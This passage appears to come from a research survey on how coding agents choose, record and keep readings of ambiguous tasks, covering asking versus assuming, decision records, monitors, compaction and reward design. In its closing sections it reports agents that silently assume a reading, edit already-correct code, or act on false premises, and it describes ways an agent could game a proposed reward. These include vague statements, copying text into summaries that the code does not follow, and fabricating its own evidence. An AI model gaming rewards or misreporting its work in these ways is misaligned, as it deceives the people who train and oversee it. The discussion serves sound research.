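False alarms would also distort an estimate of how common oscillation is. In the 2% example, the detector flags 6.7% of runs, more than three times the true share. A researcher who knew r and f could correct for this:

estimated share = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2%. But if the real false-alarm rate were 6% and the researcher still assumed 5%, the estimate would rise to about 3.2%. For rare behaviour, it is safer to check the flagged runs by hand, along with a random sample of the others.

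A second detector can do some of this checking. If it also has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it would keep about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, for a precision of 87%. For example, a quick search for undone edits could run first, followed by the test of the readings. Their mistakes would probably overlap, though, since an agent that deliberately tries out both readings could cause false alarms in both.

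False alarms do more harm in a live monitor than in a later review of the logs. In the ToolPulse pilot, an unassisted agent that lacked a testing library installed it. An agent that received reminders about its failed commands first tried to write replacement code, and went back to installing the library only after more failures.

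## Recording and surfacing the chosen reading during the work

A live monitor can step in only after something in the trace looks wrong, and by then the agent may have built part of a second program. If the agent writes down its reading of the task when it chooses one, it can check later edits against that note, and the user can object before much code depends on the choice.

### Ask, assume or proceed silently

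An agent that receives the request "sessions should expire after 30 minutes" can ask the user when the 30 minutes start. It can also choose a reading, tell the user which one it chose and that another was possible, and continue working. This is called surfacing. Or it can choose a reading without telling the user, as Claude Code did when it left the weakest signals out of its gravitational-wave test.

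Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, counted these behaviours in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed or blurred details in research questions, such as the time period or a technical term, then used a language model to sort the agents' responses into three categories. In "Ask" responses, the agent asked for clarification instead of answering. In "Assume" responses, it recognised the gap, stated an assumption and answered. In "Unaware" responses, it answered with no sign of having noticed the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels (κ = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

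These are the results for the vaguest versions of the questions. The ranges cover three benchmarks.

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

An "unaware" agent may have noticed the gap without mentioning it in its recorded reasoning or its answer, but the result for the user is the same as if it hadn't noticed.

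In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than unaware runs. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice serious gaps but miss mild ones, where a guess is often good enough.

The experiment also couldn't measure the main benefit of surfacing, because no user could reply. One question was about the trapping nets of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*. When the researchers replaced the name with "a fungus", DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of system and wrote partly about the fruiting bodies of other fungi. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A user who read that explanation could have corrected the agent in a few words.

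### A decision record for the session project

A decision record is a lasting note of the reading chosen, the alternatives rejected and what would justify a change. Suppose the agent finds the compliance document before it writes any code, and chooses reading A. Its record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Sessions should expire after 30 minutes" |
| Reading chosen | The clock starts at login (A) |
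| Alternative rejected | The clock restarts with every click (B) |
| Reason | The compliance document requires a new password every half hour |
| Status | The agent's choice, not yet confirmed by the user |
| Test | Log in at minute 0, click at minute 20, send a request at minute 35; A shows the login page |
| Reopen if | The user specifies when the clock starts, or the compliance document turns out not to apply |

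It is useful to record the rejected alternative in a line because the agent may otherwise rediscover it. In the Django project, the agent thinks of B hours later, while building a long form. With the record in its context, the agent can see that it already considered B and why it rejected it. The status line keeps the harness from presenting a guess as fact when it summarises the history.

When the agent chooses a reading, it should also write down the conditions for reopening that choice. If it writes them later, it can pick conditions that justify what it wants to do by then. The harness should also put the record into every new context window, since an agent may never open a file it has forgotten about, and Salle and colleagues saw no gain from saving the full history to a file.

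Two sentences are enough to tell the user which reading the agent chose: "Sessions now end 30 minutes after login because of the compliance rule. If you meant 30 minutes of inactivity, I can change it."

### When to stay, switch or ask

Suppose the agent has built A and then learns that the compliance document covers only staff accounts. This meets a reopening condition. The agent now thinks that A is right with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.55. A program that matches what the user wants is worth 100, and one that doesn't is worth nothing. Moving to B would cost 20 in rework. If the user's answer is reliable and a question costs q, including the delay, then:

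staying = 0.45 × 100 = 45

switching = 0.55 × 100 − 20 = 35

asking = 0.45 × 100 + 0.55 × (100 − 20) − q = 89 − q

So the agent should ask if the question costs less than 44. If it can't ask, it should stay with A, even though B is now more likely to be right.

More generally, let b be the probability of B, V the value of success and R the cost of rework. Switching from A to B beats staying when bV − R > (1 − b)V, which simplifies to:

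b > 1/2 + R/(2V)

With these numbers, the threshold is 0.60. If moving back also takes 20 units of rework, an agent that has built B should return to A only when b falls below 0.40. Between 0.40 and 0.60, it should keep whichever reading it has. Suppose its estimate of b goes from 0.45 to 0.55, back to 0.45 and up to 0.55 again. An agent that always follows the likelier reading switches three times and does 60 units of rework, while one that follows the rule never switches.

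The rule gives much less protection when rework takes little effort. At R = 2, the thresholds are 0.51 and 0.49, so the same wavering would cause three switches. But in the Django project, R should cover the tests, the help pages and, as in Tewari's model, anything the user has planned around the first choice, as well as the one changed setting.

The most an agent should pay for an answer is:

maximum cost of a question = the smaller of b(V − R) and (1 − b)(V + R)

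These two terms are the gains from asking rather than staying and from asking rather than switching. With V = 100 and R = 20, an answer is worth 4 at b = 0.05, 48 at b = 0.60 and 6 at b = 0.95, so it is worth most when the agent is close to switching. Asking before writing any code would be better still, because it avoids a 55% chance of losing 20 to rework, an average loss of 11.

Stating an assumption falls between asking and silence. Suppose the user notices and corrects a wrong assumption with probability c, and rework costs 40 by then:

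assuming and saying so = 45 + c × 0.55 × (100 − 40) = 45 + 33c

If the user catches half of the wrong assumptions, this is worth 61.5. If the agent puts the note where nobody reads it, the user catches none of them (c = 0), and the note is worth no more to the user than having no note.

Users can also answer carelessly. If one answer in ten is wrong and the agent follows it anyway, the value of asking falls from 89 to 79.2, before any deduction for asking the question. This is still far better than staying or switching without an answer.

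The weak point is b, because the agent has to estimate it. A model that has settled on A will estimate b to be near zero and so won't ask.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how coding agents handle bug reports with missing details, using models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o shortened the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, often removing code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full report, the short report alone, or the short report plus a simulated user who had the full one.

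When the instructions required the agent to ask questions, every model fixed more bugs than with the short report alone, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full report, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. But the simulated user also had information about which files needed changing, which real users may not have.

In another experiment, asking was optional, and the agent received either a full or a short report:

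| Model and instruction | Short reports where it didn't ask | Full reports where it asked anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that it may ask | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told that it may ask | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to check that nothing is missing | 9% | 24% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, with any of three instructions | 100% | 0% |

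Needless questions add up if most requests are clear. If 100 of 1,000 requests were unclear, then at these rates Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the stronger instruction would ask questions on 91 of them and on 216 of the 900 clear ones, so 70% of its questions would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical, would ask questions on 82 unclear requests and 27 clear ones.

The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking. Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. An agent on the session project should likewise search the repository for a timeout policy before asking, since the search takes none of the user's time.

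These models are old, but Ji and colleagues still found in their 2026 study that willingness to ask varied widely, and Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom asked about missing constraints.

Part of the reason may be a general tendency to act. Mehta gave four models reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code in at least 60% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting no change in 40%.

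### Commitment in older theories of agents

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) analyses intention through the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. A fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when certain specified conditions hold. The decision record is a relativized commitment, because the agent keeps A unless one of the reopening conditions comes true.

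*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies in a formal logic of beliefs, goals and intentions. The last column applies them to an agent that is halfway through building A when the user writes, "I meant 30 minutes of inactivity."

| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | After the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It finishes A |
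| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or that success is impossible | It finishes A, which is still possible |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or the intention no longer matches its goals | It drops A, if it accepts the correction as its new goal |

A coding agent needs to be open-minded about its reading of the task, but it can be more stubborn about its methods. Rao and Georgeff describe a mixed strategy of this kind, in which the agent is free to change its ends but doesn't reconsider the means it has chosen for them. In the session project, the reading is an end, and the choice between a Django setting and custom code is a means.

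They prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, assuming that no agent keeps an intention forever. A second theorem is that the agent is certain to have actually succeeded only if its beliefs are true. An agent that intends to build B could run a test with an inactive user and wrongly conclude that it has built B, because A also passes that test.

A single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs while it performs them. Compaction can make the agent lose some of those beliefs, and a decision record protects one of them.

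This work defines kinds of commitment, but it doesn't determine how often to check a reading or how much evidence should change it, which the threshold of 0.60 sets. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares bold agents, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Reconsidering takes effort and is useful only if it changes the choice. It is also risky for a language model, which may choose differently between A and B by chance each time it reconsiders the request. Long coding runs often go for hours without new information about what the user wants. A mostly bold agent that reconsiders after a few specified events therefore seems a better fit than one that rethinks the request at every step.

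### Stating a reading before the first edit

Mehta tested two instructions that took effect before an agent's first edit. One required the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its strategy for fixing it. The other required it to write and run a small failing test. Each row covers 250 runs with the instruction and 250 without:

| Instruction | Model | Bugs fixed | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
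| State the interpretation | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.2% → 64.8% | 53.3 → 50.3 |
| State the interpretation | GPT-5 | 44.4% → 46.0% | 10.5 → 11.7 |
| Write a failing test | GPT-5 | 44.4% → 44.0% | 10.5 → 17.2 |

These changes amount to one fewer success, four more and one fewer. In the last row, GPT-5 with the failing test gained eight successes in three projects but lost nine in the other two. Mehta thinks that in those two, writing the test used up effort that the harder tasks needed.

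The failing test also reduced the number of tasks on which GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in all five runs, from 19 to 16. But GPT-5 submitted no patch in six of these runs. That could account for the drop, so the drop doesn't show that the test corrected any misreadings.

These experiments measured whether stating an interpretation makes the final program correct. They didn't measure whether it helps the agent keep that interpretation, which is the main purpose of a decision record. The agents were also told to state only one interpretation, and no user read it. In the Astropy case, an agent that reads the report as a request for a warning can say so and then write the warning.

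The redrawing model predicts roughly this result. A record that makes the agent more likely to keep its reading saves rework but doesn't make the final reading more likely to be right. To improve accuracy, the record has to prompt the user to correct the reading or lead the agent to look for evidence.

### Keeping the record out of the summary

A harness can carry a record through compaction, as Wang and colleagues showed with a separate program that preserves side constraints. After every user message, a small language model receives that message, the agent's previous reply and the list of constraints so far. It looks for instructions that should apply for the rest of the session, rewrites each new one as a single sentence, and adds it to the list with a short quotation as evidence. When the harness compacts the history, it attaches the list after the summary.

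| Type of history | Kept by ordinary compaction | Kept by the separate list | Compliance, without → with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% → 96.2% |
| Research agent | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% → 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% → 93.4% |

Guessing between the two next steps offered would score about 50% on compliance. Processing a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds. Telling the summariser to preserve constraints worked much less well, keeping at most 37.6% of them in the chat histories.

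But this program wouldn't record that the agent chose reading A, because it extracts constraints only from the user's messages. It might not even record the user's answer about when the clock starts, because its instructions exclude requirements that apply only to the current task. It includes an instruction only if that instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several messages later. To preserve a reading, the agent or the harness would have to add an entry when the agent chooses it.

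The program's update step also only adds entries, so an instruction could stay on the list after the user withdraws it. A decision record needs a way to replace entries, or it will keep bringing back a reading the user has rejected.

### What happens without a stored commitment

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) studied an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games. Ordinary code stores the agent's goals and plans, and the language model can only propose changes to them. When Arjmandi switched off the stored plan, which served as a commitment mechanism, goal abandonment rose from 0 to 1. This measure is the share of steps on which the agent neither took the planned action nor acted on the planned target.

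This result is weak support for decision records because the measure almost guarantees it. When the stored plan was off, the software still computed the plan the full system would have followed and scored the agent against it, without showing it to the agent. A score of 1 therefore means the agent didn't follow a plan it couldn't see. The result also comes from one game, and the score was defined in only two of the three runs without the stored plan. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level, so there is no evidence that following the plan helped.

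The Switch-SWE module is probably the closest test in coding. Its task notes helped agents resume work after interruptions, but the notes were introduced together with other changes.

Arjmandi's system has another feature that would suit a decision record. The code accepts a theory about the game as tested only if the model logged a prediction before acting and the result matched. In the session project, the agent would log that an active user should see the login page at minute 35, then run the test. Arjmandi warns that a wrong theory can still pass if the test doesn't distinguish it from the right one, and a test with an inactive user wouldn't distinguish them.

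### Responding to errors without dropping the reading

A decision record can make a wrong reading harder to correct. Suppose the user wants A and the agent chooses A with probability 0.8. If the record prevents all switching, one run in five will build B from start to finish. The record may also seem more authoritative as the run goes on, because the agent sees it in every new context window, even though it still rests on the same early guess.

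In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that recovering from errors is a normal part of successful work. They analysed 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators made the final decisions. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Where such signs appeared, agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs.

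That gap probably exaggerates the difference in behaviour. The researchers counted responses only up to the point after which a run never recovered. In failed runs, that point came a median of one step after the decisive error. Successful runs had no such cutoff, so their agents had more time to respond.

False premises caused 30.7% of the failures, more than any other type of error. In one run, an agent had to create a shared directory at a particular location. It tried to use `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights, and got an error that `sudo` was not found. The error meant only that `sudo` was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. If it had written "no permission" in a lasting record, the mistake would have survived compaction too. A reopening condition such as "creating the directory without `sudo` works" would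 have let it check the premise with one command.

Responding to a sign of error is useful only if the agent responds to the right problem. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of the time after the point of no recovery repairing the wrong thing, and these repairs made up 39% of all the wasted steps. A decision record can help here by separating problems with the code from doubts about the reading:

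| Event in the session project | What it calls into question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test for A fails after an edit | The code | Repair the edit and keep A |
| Slow users lose a long form | The design | Keep A, save drafts automatically and tell the user |
| The harness compacts the history | Nothing | Reload the record |
| The compliance document turns out to cover only staff accounts | The reading | Decide again whether to stay, switch or ask |
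| The user wants every click to restart the clock | The reading | Switch to B and replace the record |

The first two events are the most likely to make the agent switch from reading A to reading B if it has no record of its choice. An agent with a record still responds to both events but doesn't have to change its reading.

A written record of the chosen reading could also help a monitor. Zhao and colleagues had a separate model read the beginning of a run and judge whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. For failures in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. But the model seldom gave advance warning. A monitor that relied on a wrong decision record could also approve the misreading and raise an alarm when the agent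 corrected it.

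## Training agents to commit, ask and keep a choice

Decision records and monitors leave the model unchanged, but training could make it more likely to ask about an unclear request, or to keep a choice once it has made one. Coding agents get much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and an update makes the tokens in better attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 if the final program passes the task's tests and 0 if it doesn't.

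### Why final test results hide switching

Suppose a model attempts the session request four times, and the tests require reading A, in which the clock starts at login. A common method compares each reward with the group's average:

| Run | Readings | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A A | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | A A B B A | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | A B B B B | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | B B B B B | 0 | −0.5 |

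The last column sets the strength and direction of the update. Runs 1 and 2 end with the same files, so the update reinforces both equally, including the tokens where run 2 switched to B. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) makes the general point that tests on a project's final state can't show how the agent produced the patch.

The redrawing model leads to the same conclusion. The average reward depends on p, the chance of choosing A, but not on s, the chance of keeping a reading at each decision point, so training on that reward does not favor a higher s.

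Training can still reduce switching by raising p. With s = 0.95 and 200 decision points, raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 lowers the expected number of switches from 3.18 to 0.20. But this works only if the model can learn which reading the tests will require. If half the users who send this request want A and half want B, the model can't learn to guess better, so p stays near one half, where switching is most frequent.

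Developers may also remove such requests from the training data. The Qwen Team filters out tasks with unclear instructions because the tests for those tasks give unreliable rewards. This makes sense for teaching a model to fix bugs, but it gives the model less practice at choosing between readings.

Rework does have an indirect cost if the reward includes a penalty for effort. The Cursor Research Team describes one in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model that the company trained for its code editor:

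penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With illustrative values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, an extra unit adds 0.5 at x = 3 and 0.1 at x = 99. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy tasks and think longer on hard ones. As a side effect, rebuilding a feature adds least to the penalty in long runs, where an agent has the most chances to switch.

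### Learning which questions to ask

An agent that asks questions at the start may never need to choose between readings by itself. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to write such questions for a separate coding agent. They first sorted the information missing from 112 unclear bug reports into six kinds, such as error messages and descriptions of the expected behaviour. Then they removed one to three kinds of information from other reports and ran an agent on 700 of the edited reports. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

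To see which missing information mattered most, they trained a simple model to predict success from the kinds of information still present, and used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind contributed to the predictions. Error information contributed most (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain.

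The paper also argues that users most often omit less valuable information, but its figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the unclear reports and error information from 33%, while a table gives the reverse. If the table is right, users most often omit error information, which is the most valuable kind.

A question is useful only if the user can answer it. In the study, a question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as a stack trace, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state.

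Both findings went into the reward, which averages four scores between 0 and 1:

reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4

The first score falls if the report already answers a question, and the second falls if the model reuses the same questions across reports. The third is the share of questions that can be answered. The fourth weights each question by how important the information it seeks is. A set of questions that fails one stage gets no credit for later stages, so the model can't earn answerability points by asking about facts already in the report.

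The researchers didn't use the coding agent's success as the reward because scoring each set of questions would then require a full coding run, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped.

They started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model. It first learned to imitate 3,000 examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then practised on 1,000 further reports with the reward. The test used 250 reports from other projects, and a simulated user answered from the full report:

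| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| Trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Trained with all four scores | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The small model fixed only three more bugs than GPT-5, so they did about equally well, but the small model asked 41% fewer questions. It is less clear why the answerability score matters so much. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context. But GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the model trained without that score (0.339 against 0.341), and with their help the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs.

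The weights suit bug reports better than requests with two readings. The question "Does the clock start at login or at the last click?" is about expected behaviour, which has a weight of 0.105, compared with 0.340 for error information. Training with these weights would do little to encourage a model to ask the one question that separates reading A from reading B. The model also asks only once, before the work starts, so it can't ask when the agent is about to switch readings hours later.

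### When to stop asking

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used a simpler reward for a different task, writing prompts for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen3-8B asked a simulated user questions and then wrote its own description:

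reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The model trained on 290 descriptions, with 32 conversations about each description in a training step. During training, it always asked one question per hidden detail unless an impatient user stopped it.

On 78 new descriptions with a patient user, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. But training apparently didn't teach the model when to stop asking. When it could decide when to stop, it usually asked too little and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details on average.

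Training also helped when people answered the model's questions. In a study with 76 participants and 456 rounds, the trained model's final images were closer to the target, although participants answered only 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but the rounds took less time.

This reward gives partial credit, which makes sense for images because a picture that gets 78% of the missing details right is probably close to what the user wanted. But in the session project, an agent could recover every detail except when the clock starts and still build the wrong program.

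### Learning to list the readings

A model can also learn to point out that a request has several readings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to list each reading with its answer. One request was for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query.

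The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

ambiguous request: valid answers found / all valid answers

clear request: correct answers given / all answers given

The first formula rewards the model for finding every reading. The second discourages it from inventing alternatives, since a correct answer with one needless alternative scores 0.5. Training requires the correct answers but no written explanations of the readings.

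On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid query 74.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for the same model after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8% with only a prompt. The trained model still invented alternatives, especially on questions about a text, where only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct. For some readings, it wrote only that the question was ambiguous, and some of its queries didn't match the readings beside them.

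This would train a coding agent only in the first step, surfacing the different readings of a task. The model gives all its answers in one response, so it never has to choose one and keep it through hours of work.

### Learning to stay with a line of thought

Lowering the probability of words such as "alternatively" discourages every change of approach, good or bad. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried to discourage only the unnecessary ones. Their method builds training examples from a model's own solutions to competition mathematics problems:

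1. Find the points where the model changes its line of thought. Either the next step begins with a phrase such as "another way", or the model is unusually uncertain about its next token on both sides of the break.
2. Go back to the thought before the change and make the model continue it, with words such as "wait" and "but" almost impossible to produce.
3. Keep the continuation only if it reaches the correct answer.
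4. Train the model to prefer that continuation to what it originally wrote after the change.

For each pair, the training minimises:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of the steady version − average log-probability of the original) − γ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the loss responds, and γ is the target lead for the steady version. Averaging per token keeps the difference in length between the two versions from distorting the comparison, since the steady one is usually much shorter.

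Across four models and four benchmarks, the training shortened answers by 19–35% on average and raised accuracy by 1.85 to 4.0 percentage points. The penalty on switching words changed answer length by at most 1.3%. All the training problems were mathematical, but the benefits extended to programming. For example, Qwen3-8B rose from 71.8% to 83.2% on short programming problems.

Training a model to persist could also make it stick to its mistakes. Peng and colleagues checked this by giving models a wrong first thought and letting them continue. The smallest model recovered in 20.3% of cases after the training, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. The training didn't seem to entrench errors, though both models still failed to recover in more than 70% of cases.

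The method could probably be adapted to readings of a task. When the agent switched from A to B, the software would restore the files, make the agent continue with A, and keep the result if it passed the tests. Each example would require another long coding run. The examples would also never include a case in which switching was the better choice. If the agent started with B and the user wanted A, the forced continuation with B would fail the tests, and the software would discard it.

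### Learning to carry work across summaries

Compaction can remove the text that keeps a choice stable, so some developers now train models on runs that include compaction. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe first-hand how Cursor does this. Whenever the context reaches a fixed length during a training run, the model summarises its work, then continues from the summary, its plan and the remaining tasks.

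When the run ends, every token the model wrote gets the final reward, including the tokens in the summaries. Training therefore encourages summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost something important.

Cassano and Rush report that compaction caused half as many errors with this training as with a carefully written summary prompt. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for summaries produced with the prompt. These tests used Cursor's own benchmark of requests from its engineers.

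They also published a summary from a 170-turn run in which the model had to make the game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. The summary starts with the user's goal and lists the problems that were still unsolved. It also explains why the standard C library wouldn't work there, which could stop a later context from trying it again. This explanation is close to a decision record, but it covers the choice of a method rather than a reading of the task.

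Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, separated two possible sources of improvement. The model might learn to write better summaries, or it might only get used to working from them. They trained one version on all its tokens and another on everything except the summaries. The first column of results comes from 200 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the second from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

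| GLM-4.5-Air, with compaction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained, except on its summaries | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Trained on everything | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Most of the gain on SWE-bench came without training on the summaries, while nearly all of the gain on Terminal-Bench came from including them in training. In a separate test, Li and colleagues kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent's score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They chose not to reward summary quality separately because a hand-written measure might miss the details that later work needs.

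### Correcting the agent while it works

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to compact its context, for example after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts the repair. The base model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely compacted even when its instructions explained how. The researchers therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, review each step before it took effect.

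If the agent compacted at a bad time, left an important file out of its summary or repeated a search it had already finished, the reviewer replaced that step with a better one, and the agent continued from there. Of the 1,052 resulting trajectories, 24% taught the model when to compact, 53% what to write in the summary and 23% how to continue afterwards. The model was first trained to imitate these trajectories, then trained with reinforcement learning, where the only reward was for whether the final patch passed the tests.

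| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, full history | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Base model, compaction at a fixed length | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| AutoCompact, imitation only | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, imitation and reinforcement learning | 39.6% | 24.5% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but compaction may explain only a small part of it. Zhang and colleagues ran the fully trained model again and ignored its requests to compact. Its success rate fell by 19.9 percentage points with a budget of $0.10 per task, but by only 1.9 points at $4.00. Compaction therefore mainly saved money, and reinforcement learning had presumably also made the model better at programming. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without compaction, so it can't separate the two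 effects.

Reinforcement learning improved the summaries. The share that omitted important information about the task or files fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, according to a keyword search with some manual checks. In one Django task, the model trained only by imitation wrote in its summary that a syntax error was unresolved but proposed to finish anyway, and its patch failed because of a syntax error. The fully trained model planned to test its work before finishing and solved the task.

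AutoCompact always keeps the user's original request in the context. This preserves the words "sessions should expire after 30 minutes", but not the agent's choice between A and B. Training on final test results may not teach the model to preserve that choice either. If a summary omits the choice and the agent chooses again with the same probabilities, the average reward stays the same, as in the redrawing model. Only the extra work and risk of the rework would lead training to favour summaries that keep the choice.

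### A proposal for rewarding stable readings

As of December 2026, no published method seems to train an agent to keep its reading of a task and revise it only for good reasons. The following is a proposal that nobody has tested. Each run would get:

score = T + 0.1D + 0.1K + 0.2E − 0.1U

- T is 1 if the final program passes the tests for the reading the user wanted.
- D is 1 if the agent states its reading and a real alternative before the first edit that depends on the choice.
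- K is the share of compactions after which the code still follows the same reading, unless new information justifies a change.
- E is 1 if the agent revises its reading after evidence that should change it, −1 if it does so after irrelevant information, and 0 otherwise.
- U is the number of unexplained returns, up to a maximum of three.

The weights are only examples, but they ensure that any correct run scores higher than any wrong one. A wrong run scores at most 0.4, while a correct run scores at least 0.5, which is its score with three unexplained returns and a revision after irrelevant information.

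Training would need pairs of tasks with the same request but different users, one who wants A and one who wants B. In some runs, a document or a reply would show partway through whether the user wants A or B. In others, a similar document would be irrelevant. The agent could ask a simulated user questions, with a small penalty for asking. A test such as the one with clicks at minutes 20 and 35 would label each saved version of the code.

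Suppose all four runs from the first table state their reading, and each has one compaction between points 2 and 3, with no new evidence:

| Run | T | D | K | U | Score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | +0.55 |
| A A B B A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.35 |
| A B B B B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| B B B B B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.45 |

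The steady run now does better than the one that switched. But because half of the group failed, the update would still encourage everything in the run that switched, including the switch back. It would be better to penalize only the tokens where the agent made the unexplained change.

### How each term could go wrong

An agent rewarded for stating its reading of a task could earn the reward with a statement that fits both readings, such as "sessions will last 30 minutes". It could also invent alternatives for clear requests, as Saparina and Lapata's model sometimes did. Requiring the agent to predict the result of a test would rule out the vague statement, and including clear requests in the training data would discourage invented alternatives. Stating a wrong reading could also make the agent more likely to keep it, as writing it in a decision record could.

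**Consistency after compaction.** If a judge compared only the summaries, an agent could copy "the clock starts at login" into each one while its code did something else. Testing the code would catch this. Less obviously, an agent could delay the choice until after the last compaction, since it can't be inconsistent before it has built either reading. A reward for consistency also favours an agent that keeps a wrong reading, as the fourth run shows.

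An agent trained to revise its choice after new evidence might learn to switch whenever it sees a new document. A penalty for reacting to irrelevant documents counters this. If relevant and irrelevant documents are equally common, an agent that always switches gains nothing on average. An agent might also write its own evidence, such as a failing test that requires the other reading, so files it created shouldn't count as evidence. If useful evidence always arrives in a similar form, the agent may learn to recognise that form and ignore real evidence that looks different.

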